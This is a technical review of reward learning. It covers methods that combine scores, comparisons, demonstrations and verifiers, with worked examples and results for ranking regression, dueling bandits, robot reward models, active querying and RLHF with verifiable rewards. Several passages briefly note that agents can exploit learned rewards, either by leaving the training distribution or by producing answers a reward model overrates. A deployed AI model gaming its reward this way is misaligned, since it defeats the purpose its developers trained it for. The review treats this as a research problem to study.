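Each item has d numerical features and an unknown value. A score is the value plus random noise. The learner has n items, all of them ranked, and has scores for m of them chosen at random. The algorithm, called Ranking-Regression, has four steps:

1. Use comparisons to rank all n items.
2. Adjust the m scores so that they never fall as the rank rises, while keeping the total squared change as small as possible. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
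3. Give each unscored item the adjusted score of the nearest scored item below it in the ranking.
4. To predict the value of a new item, find the ranked item with the most similar features and use its value.

Take seven items, ranked from worst to best, of which the oracle scores four:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | | 6 | 5 | | 9 | |
| Adjusted score | 2 | | 5.5 | 5.5 | | 9 | |
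| Final value | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9 | 9 |

The scores of 6 and 5 contradict the ranking, so at least one is wrong, and the adjustment replaces both with their average. The ranking therefore reduces the noise in the scores and fills in the missing ones.

Xu and colleagues assumed that the value can't change abruptly when the features change slightly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average squared error is then

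m^(−2/(d+2)) with scores alone, and m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d) with scores and a perfect ranking.

With eight features, a learner that uses only scores needs 32 times as many of them to halve its error. If it also has a ranking, it needs 2.8 times as many scores to halve the first term, regardless of the number of features. Halving the second term with eight features takes 16 times as many ranked items. With a ranking, extra features therefore increase the number of comparisons needed rather than the number of scores. Xu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

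The learner still needs some scores. Xu and colleagues make a weaker assumption than the Bradley-Terry model, only that each comparison is more likely right than wrong, so error rates don't show how far apart two values are. They consider it unnatural that models like Bradley-Terry would let a learner recover values without any scores.

If the ranking puts a share ν of all pairs in the wrong order, the extra error is at most of order √ν. The paper's best lower bound is of order ν². For 1% of pairs, these are 0.1 and 0.0001, so the bounds don't determine how much a flawed ranking hurts. A learner can protect itself by fitting the data with and without the ranking, then keeping the version that better predicts held-out scores.

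In a simulation with eight features and 1,000 items, a perfect ranking plus about 50 noisy scores gave nearly the same accuracy as 1,000 exact scores without a ranking. With 100 scores and noise added to the ranking, one version of the algorithm kept its advantage until the ranking noise was about twice as large as the noise in the scores.

The ranking can even be based on a slightly different quantity from the one the learner predicts. In one test, the learner predicted people's real ages from photographs, using a ranking of how old they looked to other people. The ranking still helped, most clearly when the learner had fewer than 500 real ages. In another test, online workers either estimated the nightly price of an Airbnb listing or picked the more expensive of two listings. Both kinds of answer took them about the same time. For the same total working time, a learner given both kinds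 predicted actual prices considerably better than one given only estimates. The improvement was smaller when the target was the price that other workers would estimate.

### From scored items to scored trajectories

Comparisons are more informative if the value is a weighted sum of the features, w·x. Each comparison between x and x′ then shows whether w·(x − x′) is positive or negative. Comparisons can reveal only the ratios between the weights, so the scores have to supply the overall scale, which is a single number.

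Xu and colleagues' second algorithm follows this division. It uses the comparisons to find a vector v of length one that points in the same direction as w, then estimates the scale r from the scores y by least squares:

r = Σ (v·xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ (v·xᵢ)²

The estimate of w is rv. The table gives the error rates, again without constants and logarithms. In its last two rows, n is the number of comparisons, which are free of errors.

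| What the learner assumes | Scores alone | Scores and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The value changes gradually | m^(−2/(d+2)) | m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d) |
| Weighted sum, random comparisons | d/m | 1/m + d/n |
| Weighted sum, comparisons chosen by the learner | d/m | 1/m + a term that shrinks exponentially in n/d |

With 50 features, 10 scores plus plenty of comparisons are about as good as 500 scores alone. In a simulation with 50 features, random comparisons saved money only if a score cost more than about five times as much as a comparison. In the Airbnb data, which had ten features, 50 comparisons were enough, and accuracy then depended mainly on the number of scores.

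The weighted sum is the case closest to inverse reinforcement learning. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a trajectory's return is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. Let x be the coffee owner's reward for stepping on the rug and y her reward for reaching the desk, both now treated as unknown. The rug route returns x + 0.9y, the hallway 0.81y and the garden 0.656y. If she prefers the garden to the rug, x must be below −0.244y. If a return oracle then gives the hallway a value of 8.1, y is 10 and x is below −2.4. Comparisons of routes with other combinations of delay and steps on the rug would further narrow the possible ratios of x to y, and the hallway's value would still set the scale.

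Researchers first used scores in IRL without comparisons. El Asri and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, had an expert score whole trajectories. The learner then solves a regression problem:

minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·φ(τᵢ))²

Here yᵢ is the score of trajectory τᵢ, and φ(τᵢ) is the vector of its discounted feature totals. With scores of 5 for the rug route and 8.1 for the hallway, the equations are x + 0.9y = 5 and 0.81y = 8.1, so y = 10 and x = −4. The expert judges the trajectories, so they can come from any policy, including a bad one, and the regression doesn't require transition probabilities. El Asri and colleagues found that learning from scores outperformed standard IRL in synthetic problems, depending on the quality of the trajectories. Burchfiel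 and colleagues found that their method tolerated errors in the scores.

Much of Xu and colleagues' theory doesn't carry over to agents that act on a learned reward. Their guarantees concern the average error on new items from the same distribution as the old ones, but an agent that maximises a learned reward can leave that distribution, as agents trained on frozen rewards did in Atari games. Their general algorithm would also give the agent little help in choosing among the best items, because it assigns the same value to every item ranked above the best one that was directly evaluated.

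The term n^(−2/d) also shrinks more slowly as the number of features d grows. A fragment of 50 steps with ten sensor readings per step has 500 features, so halving the term would take 2²⁵⁰ times as many ranked fragments. Reward models don't treat a fragment as one point with 500 coordinates, because they estimate a reward for each step and add these up. The agent also needs these step rewards for planning, and a table of values for whole trajectories doesn't provide them.

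### Finding the best option without measuring the others

A learner needs much less information if it only has to find the best option. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options whose average rewards it doesn't know. In *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let the learner in every round both try one option to observe a reward and have two options compared. The only connection they assume between rewards and comparisons is that the option with the higher average reward wins more than half of the comparisons between the two, so an option with a much higher average reward may win only slightly more than half.

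The learner pays for time spent on poor options, and this cost is called regret. Let μₖ be the average reward of option k, with option 1 the best. Trying option k adds its reward gap, μ₁ − μₖ, to the reward regret. The comparison gap of option k is the amount by which option 1's chance of beating it exceeds one half. Each comparison adds the average of the two options' comparison gaps to the comparison regret. The total is

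R = α × reward regret + (1 − α) × comparison regret

where α sets the relative importance of the two.

To become confident that option k isn't the best, the learner needs enough evidence. If it tries option k N times and compares it with the best option M times in T rounds, then roughly

N kl(μₖ, μ₁) + M kl(pₖ, ½) ≥ log T

Here pₖ is the chance that option k beats option 1, and kl(p, q) measures how quickly observations with probability p reveal that the probability isn't q. Both the evidence and the regret are sums, so the cheapest plan is to use only the source that costs less per unit of evidence. The lowest possible regret from option k is therefore about

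log T × min{ α(μ₁ − μₖ)/kl(μₖ, μ₁), (1 − α)(½ − pₖ)/(2 kl(pₖ, ½)) }

Wang and colleagues omit the 2 in the last denominator because their bound adds the gaps of the two compared options, although their definition of regret averages them. In some problems, comparing option k with a different good option adds even less regret.

Suppose the options are three styles of answering questions. The reward is 1 if an answer passes a test, and a reader makes the comparisons. Style A passes 90% of the time. Style B passes almost as often but is badly written, and style C reads well but is often wrong. The table uses T = 10,000 and α = 0.5.

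| | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the test | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chance that A wins a comparison | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Regret from ruling it out by rewards | 18.8 (753 tries) | 3.6 (18 tries) |
| Regret from ruling it out by comparisons | 3.6 (48 comparisons) | 23.0 (1,839 comparisons) |

Under the best plan, the learner uses comparisons to rule out style B and rewards to rule out style C, for a total regret of 7.2. If a separate algorithm handled each source, each would have to rule out both styles, and the total regret would be 49. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only as T grows without limit.

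The learner doesn't know in advance which source suits which option. Wang and colleagues' simpler algorithm keeps one list of candidates, samples them all equally with both sources, and removes an option as soon as either source shows it to be inferior. Until then, the algorithm incurs both kinds of regret for that option. Its guarantee for comparisons also gets worse as the number of options grows.

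In each round, their better algorithm uses one source to explore an option and the other source on the option that currently looks best. If it explores by trying C directly, for example, it can compare A with itself, which adds no regret. It randomly chooses which source to explore with, picking comparisons with probability α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), and sets an option aside once either source has provided enough evidence against it.

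With α = 0.5, this means tossing a fair coin. In the example, the learner sets B aside after about 48 comparisons. By then it has also tried B about 48 times, which adds only 1.2 to the regret. It sets C aside after about 18 tries, and the 18 or so comparisons made alongside them add 0.2. The total is 8.6, not far above the minimum of 7.2. Random choice works well here because the more informative source lets the learner set an option aside before the other source has added much regret. Wang and colleagues proved that the algorithm's regret stays within a constant factor of the minimum if the best option is also the most informative opponent for every other option. If α is 0 or 1, using one of the sources adds no regret, and the total regret stays bounded however long the learner continues.

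In simulations with 16 options and 200,000 rounds, sharing one candidate list reduced regret by 81% compared with keeping a separate list for each source. The better algorithm reduced regret by a further factor of about 41.

None of these algorithms recovers a reward function. After 18 tries, the estimate of C's pass rate has a standard error of 0.12, and the learner has no reason to improve it. The algorithms also never convert a win in a comparison into an amount of reward. If someone later asked how much worse C is than B, or added a penalty for using A, the learner would have to collect more data.

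### Averaging reward models trained on different feedback

A simple way to combine sources with neural networks is to train a separate reward model on each and average their predictions. Metz and colleagues tried this with six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A correction is an improved version of a fragment. A description gives the average reward of a group of similar steps, so it is a kind of step oracle.

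The experiments used ten environments: six simulated robots that walk, run, hop or swim, one task with a robot arm, and three driving tasks. Each reward model learned from 10,000 pieces of feedback. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. A second version of the average gave less weight to models whose predictions were less certain.

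On Half Cheetah, agents trained on the averaged reward did as well as agents trained on the best single kind of feedback. On the walking robot Walker2d, they did no better than the average of the agents trained on a single kind, and sometimes worse. In a smaller preliminary experiment on Half Cheetah, every pair that excluded corrections did better than either kind of feedback alone. Adding corrections, the weakest kind in that experiment, made the combinations worse. Averaging therefore seems to help when the kinds of feedback are of similar quality, but Metz and colleagues didn't test this systematically.

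Averaging also loses much of what makes the two kinds of feedback complementary. A model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary scale, so if its predictions range from −100 to 100 and the rating model's range from 0 to 1, the comparison model mostly determines the average. The researchers rescaled each model's output in the preliminary experiment to prevent this, but rescaling discards the scale that the ratings provide. Xu and colleagues' algorithms instead use the scores to set the scale for everything else.

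The main simulated experiments generated both ratings and comparisons from the same true returns, without errors. Comparisons could therefore refine coarse ratings, but neither type of feedback had errors that the other could correct. Reward models that agreed more closely with the true reward also didn't reliably produce better agents. On the Humanoid robot, for example, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards matched the true reward relatively poorly.

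### Progress labels with comparisons

Large reward models for robots combine the two kinds of supervision more tightly, in one network. The scores are usually progress labels, which measure how much of its task a robot has completed, from 0 to 1. A program can calculate these labels from a video of a successful demonstration, so nobody has to assign them. The frame halfway through gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1.

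Progress labels are a proxy for reward. They increase at a steady rate when a robot succeeds, even if it spent half the time hesitating. They also measure only completion, so a robot that carries the coffee over the rug reaches a progress of 1, just like one that uses the hallway.

A more immediate problem is that failures have no obvious labels. If a robot carries a cup most of the way and drops it, elapsed time doesn't show how much progress is left. It is much easier to tell that a successful attempt was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used this to train a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including many failures. The model, Robometer, starts from a pretrained network that processes video and text. It takes a video and an instruction, and its training loss has three parts:

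L = L_progress + L_success + L_comparison

The progress and success terms compare the model's output for each frame with a label. For the comparison term, the model is given two videos and predicts in which one the robot better carries out the instruction. A program makes the pairs in three ways. First, it matches a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different known amounts of progress. Second, it matches videos of two different tasks and gives the instruction for only one of them. Third, it matches a successful video with a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

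Robometer's comparison term differs from the Bradley-Terry loss because the model predicts comparisons with a separate output, rather than adding up the progress of each video and comparing the totals. Comparisons can improve the progress estimates only by changing the parts of the network that both outputs share, and the two outputs can disagree.

The comparisons changed the progress estimates considerably. Liang and colleagues trained versions with and without them, then tested whether the final progress estimates put failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order. The ordering score in the table is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. The gap is the average difference in estimated final progress between successes and failures. The simulated tasks were not in the training data. The new recordings came from three universities and included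 robots that were not in the training data either.

| Training | Order, simulated tasks | Gap, simulated tasks | Order, new recordings | Gap, new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means that 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The middle row is the most informative because it shows an improvement from comparisons without any additional trajectories. The last row also adds failures, which more than doubled the number of training trajectories in the simulated experiment. Some of the last row's improvement could come from having more data of any kind, but without comparisons the model couldn't have used failures that had no progress labels.

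All three versions did well on a different test, which measured whether estimated progress rises steadily during a successful video. On the new recordings, the correlation between estimated progress and time was between 0.93 and 0.95. The model already learns from the labels how progress changes within a successful attempt, so the comparisons mainly help by putting different attempts on a common scale.

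A robot arm trained with Robometer's rewards improved from 20% to 85% success on one task in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward, an earlier reward model that learns only from progress scores, it reached 55%. These results don't isolate the effect of preference comparisons, because the models also differ in their data and outputs. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its ordering score on the new recordings was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the better version of RoboReward and 0.64 for Robometer with its own data. Much of Robometer's advantage therefore seems to come from its larger dataset.

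A comparison between whole videos doesn't show when things went wrong. A failed attempt may go well until the last second, and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore compare moments within the same attempt. They started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots. A language model and human annotators independently marked where progress stalled, fell or recovered, and other people settled disagreements. On one set of 8,146 recordings, the model and the annotators agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time.

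Suppose a robot drops a cup and picks it up again. Let p be the model's progress estimate just after the drop, and let a and b be its estimates before the drop and after the recovery. The loss for this comparison is

max(0, p − min(a, b) + margin)²

If a is 0.6, b is 0.55 and the margin is 0.1, an estimate of 0.7 after the drop gives a loss of 0.0625. Any estimate of 0.45 or less gives no loss. The annotation therefore specifies only that progress fell, and the model has to learn how far. Labels from successful attempts without such events provide the scale. Unlike in Robometer, the comparisons apply directly to the same output as the labels.

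Nie and colleagues add the change in estimated progress, γp′ − p, to the reward for completing the task, where p and p′ are the estimates before and after a step. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the cup falls. If the model's estimate wrongly rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the step adds 0.09 to the reward, whereas a fall to 0.45 would subtract 0.15. This is potential-based shaping, with estimated progress as the potential, so wrong estimates can slow learning but don't change which policies are optimal. Progress labels are therefore a safer proxy here than in a system that uses progress as the reward itself.

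The table shows average success rates on real robots after 30 minutes of training, with three tasks of each type.

| Reward during training | Precise insertion | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

The two reward models differ in their training data and in the pretrained network they start from, so the table can't show how much the new comparisons contributed. Nie and colleagues tested this separately on four simulated tasks, using the same pretrained network as Robometer and giving every agent the same amount of practice. Agents learned best when the reward model was trained on both progress labels and comparisons of moments. They learned less well when it was trained on either alone, or on progress labels and comparisons of whole attempts. However, every version started from a model that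 had already learned from progress labels, so even the version then trained on comparisons alone began with a usable scale. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well comparisons would work without one.

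## Which question should the learner ask next?

Most of the learners described so far took whatever feedback they were given. In active learning, the learner chooses its own questions, and it may need far fewer answers because it can skip questions whose answers it can already predict.

### Information per unit of cost

A learner that keeps a probability for each candidate reward can calculate how much information to expect from a question q before asking it:

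I(q) = H(answer) − E_r[H(answer | r)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. H(answer) is how unpredictable the answer is to the learner now. H(answer | r) is how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew that the true reward was r, and E_r averages this over the candidate rewards. Subtracting this average removes the uncertainty that comes from the person's errors, which reveal nothing about r. The learner asks the question with the highest I(q) per unit of cost.

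Suppose the agent choosing among outcomes A, B and C has two equally likely candidate rewards left, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0). It needs to know whether B is better than an even chance of A or C, which is worth 1.5 under both rewards. Each comparison from a Bradley-Terry judge costs 1, and each value from an oracle with σ = 0.5 costs 5.

| Question | Cost | Bits if β = 1 | Bits if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
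| Is B better than C? | 1 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Is B better than the gamble? | 1 | 0.044 | 0.61 |
| What is B worth? | 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| What is A worth? | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If β is 1, asking the oracle for B's value is the best choice, at 0.097 bits per unit of cost. The comparison with the gamble would be better only if the oracle query cost more than 11. If β is 5, that comparison is the best choice even at equal cost. Asking for A's value is useless because both candidates assign it the same value.

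A learner without probabilities can instead choose the feedback whose least helpful answer reduces the worst-case error the most, as Lazzati and Metelli propose. When the coffee robot knew only that x, the reward for stepping on the rug, was between −4.9 and −2.4, the best errorless comparison would have been with a route worth 5.35, because either answer would have halved the range.

### DemPref: a demonstration, then comparisons

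Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref, which uses demonstrations to form a prior and then refines it with comparisons that the robot chooses. The reward of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(τ), where w has a length of at most one. After the demonstrations, the probability of each w is

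b(w) ∝ exp(β_D Σᵢ w·φ(τᵢ))

where β_D is the demonstrator's rationality coefficient. The answers to comparisons then update b(w) in the usual way.

The formula for b(w) is an approximation because it omits a sum that also depends on w, taken over all the trajectories the demonstrator could have chosen instead. In the coffee example, the hallway trip includes no steps on the rug, so a learner using this formula would learn nothing about the rug from that trip. The approximation works best when the feature totals of a good trajectory point in roughly the same direction as w.

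The original version chose comparisons by "volume removal", which favours questions where the robot considers each answer equally likely. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the longer journal version, proves that showing the person two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under this rule, because her choice is unpredictable. Information gain gives the same question a score of zero, because her choice would be just as unpredictable if the robot knew w.

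In practice, volume removal often produced pairs that people could hardly tell apart. The journal version tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier to answer. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

In simulations with the original version, the estimate of w was as accurate after one demonstration and 10 comparisons as after 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm. Three demonstrations were better than one in the first two tasks but worse in the reaching task. Palan and colleagues attribute the worse result to poorer demonstrations, which concentrate the prior around the wrong values of w. The shortcut in the prior could have the same effect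 even with good demonstrations, because each one pushes w further towards its own feature totals.

They then asked 15 people to train a Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints, to reach a goal while keeping its gripper low and avoiding a box. Each person trained it twice, once by giving five demonstrations through a keyboard and once with DemPref, by giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparisons. People thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm. Some robots trained only on demonstrations learned to avoid the box so strongly that they didn't reach for the goal when the box was moved closer.

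People didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, which adds up to 11 minutes of waiting. The study also had no group that gave only comparisons, so it shows the benefit of adding comparisons to demonstrations, but not of adding demonstrations to comparisons.

### Does the order matter?

The journal version of DemPref gives a theorem that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking the questions first. A demonstration contributes the same information whenever it arrives. Questions that the robot chooses after seeing it can take it into account, whereas questions chosen earlier cannot. Therefore

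I(demonstration) + I(questions chosen after it) ≥ I(demonstration) + I(questions chosen without it)

where both question terms measure what the answers add to the demonstration.

This argument depends on who controls the feedback, not on how detailed it is, so it would equally support using a fixed set of comparisons before asking for carefully chosen demonstrations. It also assumes that the demonstrator would give the same demonstrations at any stage, but a teacher who watches the robot and then demonstrates what it got wrong may be more useful later.

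The proof is complete for one question but has a gap for several. DemPref chooses the best next question without planning further ahead, so its questions can reveal less in total than some other series would. The theorem does hold for a robot that plans the whole series optimally, because that robot could always ask the questions it would have asked without the demonstration.

The experiment mentioned at the start of this report, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, also tested putting the comparisons first. Starting with the demonstration was better in all four tasks, but the differences were small compared with the benefit of having a demonstration at all.

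*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets the program choose the type of feedback as well as the question. It can request a demonstration, a comparison, a correction of a trajectory, or a yes-or-no judgment of one. When every type was assumed to take the same effort to answer, the program requested a demonstration first and then almost always comparisons, in every task where demonstrations were available. This order was not programmed in, so the result supports DemPref's sequence.

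INQUIRE also learned more accurate rewards than DemPref on average, especially when every question had to start from the same state and further demonstrations would have repeated the first. However, the version of DemPref in that test always began with three demonstrations and used volume removal to choose its preference questions. Some of INQUIRE's advantage could therefore come from better questions rather than from being able to choose their type.

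### When to stop asking

The journal version of DemPref subtracts a cost c(q) from each question's information gain I(q), and stops asking when the difference is negative for every question. In simulations, this rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

The paper presents a proof that the rule is optimal, but the proof fails when one answer makes a later question more valuable. Suppose the owner cares about either the rug or the garden, and the robot doesn't know which. Asking which one matters yields 1 bit and costs 1.05. A detailed question about the one that matters yields 1 bit and costs 0.6. If the robot asks the detailed question without knowing which one matters, it expects only 0.5 bits, because half the time the owner would answer at random. Each question initially costs more than it is expected to yield, so a robot following the rule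 asks neither. Asking which one matters and then asking the detailed question would have yielded 2 bits at a cost of 1.65.

### Asking only about what affects the decision

Information about the reward isn't always useful for choosing a policy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only four moves, and two routes could be the best. Both collect a cherry and neither collects a pear, so the robot only needs ratings of the apple and the corn, the foods that differ between the routes. A method that tries to learn the whole reward would query all four foods.

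Their algorithm, IDRL, repeatedly draws candidate rewards from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each. From these policies, it picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then asks the question that is expected to reveal most about that difference:

q* = argmax_q I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q)

Here G(π) is the expected return of policy π. If beliefs about rewards are normally distributed, this is the question that leaves the smallest variance in G(π₁) − G(π₂).

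Suppose the coffee robot is unsure of x, the reward for the rug, and y, the reward for the desk, with a standard deviation of 10 for each. The returns of the rug and hallway routes differ by x + 0.09y, which has a variance of 100.8. Learning y exactly would lower this variance only to 100, while learning x exactly would lower it to 0.8. But a method that scores questions by how much they reveal about the whole reward would score these two equally.

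IDRL accepts state evaluations and comparisons because it treats every answer as a noisy weighted sum of rewards:

answer = Σᵢ cᵢ r(sᵢ) + noise

A weight of 1 on a single state gives that state's reward, and weights of 1 on every state in a trajectory give its undiscounted return. Weights of 1 and −1 on two states give a comparison between them. This form of comparison assumes that the probability of preferring one state rises linearly with the difference in reward, whereas the Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve.

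The table shows how far the learned policy fell short of the best one after 20 ratings of short clips. The simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal.

| How the learner chose clips | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

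Choosing questions to learn about the whole reward worked no better than choosing them at random, because the learner asked many questions about parts of the corridor that didn't affect the decision. IDRL asked better questions but took about 40 hours to run, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the other methods.

The advantage was smaller in other experiments. In a driving task, IDRL did only slightly better than seeking information about the whole reward. On eight standard simulated tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few, including Half Cheetah. The learner could ask only one type of question in each experiment, so Lindner and colleagues didn't test whether IDRL chooses well between evaluations and comparisons.

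### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

IDRL's focus on one decision is a weakness if the robot later has to make a different one. Lindner and colleagues themselves warn that the learned reward may not generalise well to other environments. If the reward needs to transfer, the learner can instead choose which environments it sees demonstrations in, since a single environment leaves some of the reward undetermined.

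*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of query. The learner has a fixed list of environments that share a reward but differ in their transition probabilities or starting states. In each round, the learner picks an environment and the expert provides one or more demonstrations in it. This suits a laboratory where changing an object's friction is easy but a skilled operator's time is expensive.

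The method starts with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments. After that, it picks the environment with the most new information relative to what it has already collected:

g(P) = max_v (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH v)

H_P is a matrix that measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in environment P depends on the reward parameters, and H is the sum of these matrices over all demonstration rounds so far. The vector v is a direction in which the parameters could change. Suppose earlier rounds gave 50 units of information about the rug and 1 about the stairs. An environment that would add 5 units about the rug has g = 5/50 = 0.1, while one that would add 1 unit about the stairs has g = 1/1 = 1, so the learner picks the second environment.

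Villin and colleagues proved that, after the warm-up, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly as

d* d / (n m)

where n is the number of rounds, m is the number of demonstrations per round, and d is the number of independent reward parameters that the environments can jointly reveal. The quantity d* is also at least d/β. Doubling the number of demonstrations thus roughly halves the bound on the loss. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up, whereas the corresponding bound for cycling through them throughout has the number of environments in place of d. In an environment outside the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner sees, because the new environment can depend on parameters that none of the others reveal.

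In one experiment, the learner had 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three possible goals. Active selection without a warm-up was the fastest method, needing 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100, but it has no guarantee. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The guarantee applies only after a long enough warm-up, and nobody can calculate the required length without knowing the reward, so the researchers used a third of the budget for it.

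The learner often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. In this model, an expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which reveals that the non-goal squares are equally good. A real person might instead give up or refuse the task.

Another experiment used sets of ten randomly generated environments and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones. When some environments in a set were much more distinctive than others, the worst loss was 0.126 with active selection alone, 0.136 with a warm-up and 0.196 with cycling. When all ten were about equally different, the worst losses were between 0.029 and 0.032, so the selection method made little difference.

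These experiments assume an expert who follows a maximum causal entropy policy with a known β, and environments small enough to solve exactly. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends active questioning to a spacecraft landing task with continuous states. The learner chose the starting state for a ten-step demonstration rather than the environment, and did substantially better than with random starting states.

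### Assumptions about cost and reliability

All these methods need a number for human effort, and the researchers mostly made these numbers up. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated the effort of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a yes-or-no verdict at 5. They then divided the information gain by the logarithm of the effort rating, so a demonstration counted as only 1.9 times as much effort as a verdict, not four times. DemPref's stopping rule requires the designer to decide how many bits a person's time is worth. When researchers tested the rule, they set this value using simulated people whose true rewards were known, which isn't possible with real users.

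People may also decline to answer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) includes the probability that a person responds to each type of request. The robot learns to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase, and it can ask for approval, corrections, rankings, demonstrations or where the person is looking. It favours types that take little effort and are likely to get a response, with a bonus for types that it has rarely received. But the robot has to know the effort and response probability for each type in advance, and the probabilities don't change as it asks more questions. The method also assumes that any answer is immediate and accurate.

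Mistaken assumptions about the judge's accuracy can do more damage when the learner chooses the questions. In the earlier choice between B and the gamble, if the judge's β is 1 but the learner assumes it is 5, the learner expects 0.61 bits of information from the comparison but gets only 0.044 on average. After a single answer, it assigns a probability of 0.92 to the candidate that fits that answer, although the judge gives the misleading answer 38% of the time. If the learner asks a question only when it expects to gain at least 0.4 bits, it then stops asking, because it estimates that less than 0.4 bits of uncertainty remains.

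INQUIRE used the same high β of 20 for every type of feedback, and its simulated teacher chose the best option it could find. Real people's reliability differs between types of feedback, which can change which type the learner should ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even if β is the same for both. A calibration phase like theirs would therefore be worth the effort before the learner starts choosing questions.

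People also differ in reliability, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, recommends choosing the comparison and the annotator together. The most reliable person isn't always the best choice. In the table of questions about A, B and C, the judge with β = 5 reveals far more when comparing B with the gamble, which are close in value. But the judge with β = 1 reveals about eight times as much when comparing B with C, because her mistakes help to show how far apart they are.

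## How are verifiers and human preferences combined in training language models?

A verifier can check as many answers as computing time allows, so a learner doesn't need to limit how often it uses one. Its scores are exact, but they cover only what it is programmed to check. A maths verifier gives a correct final answer the same score whether the explanation is clear or unreadable. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons can score any answer to any prompt, including a letter or a meal plan. But it only estimates what people would prefer, and a language model can learn during training to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

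Many developers now use RLHF alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model against a verifier. Most methods that combine the two are related to inverse reinforcement learning but are not instances of it. They infer a reward only when they fit the reward model to comparisons, without using the verifier. During policy training, they combine the reward model's score with the verifier's result using a formula that the developer chose by hand. A failed check affects only the reward for the answer that failed, whereas in a joint statistical model it would also change the estimated reward of similar answers.

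### How often each signal is wrong

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to 250 maths problems whose solutions are hard for a program to recognise.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict matching program | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| More flexible matching program | 68.4% | 0% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
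| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The figures imply that about half of the 750 answers were correct. So about a quarter of the answers that the more flexible program rejected were correct, although it accepted only correct ones.

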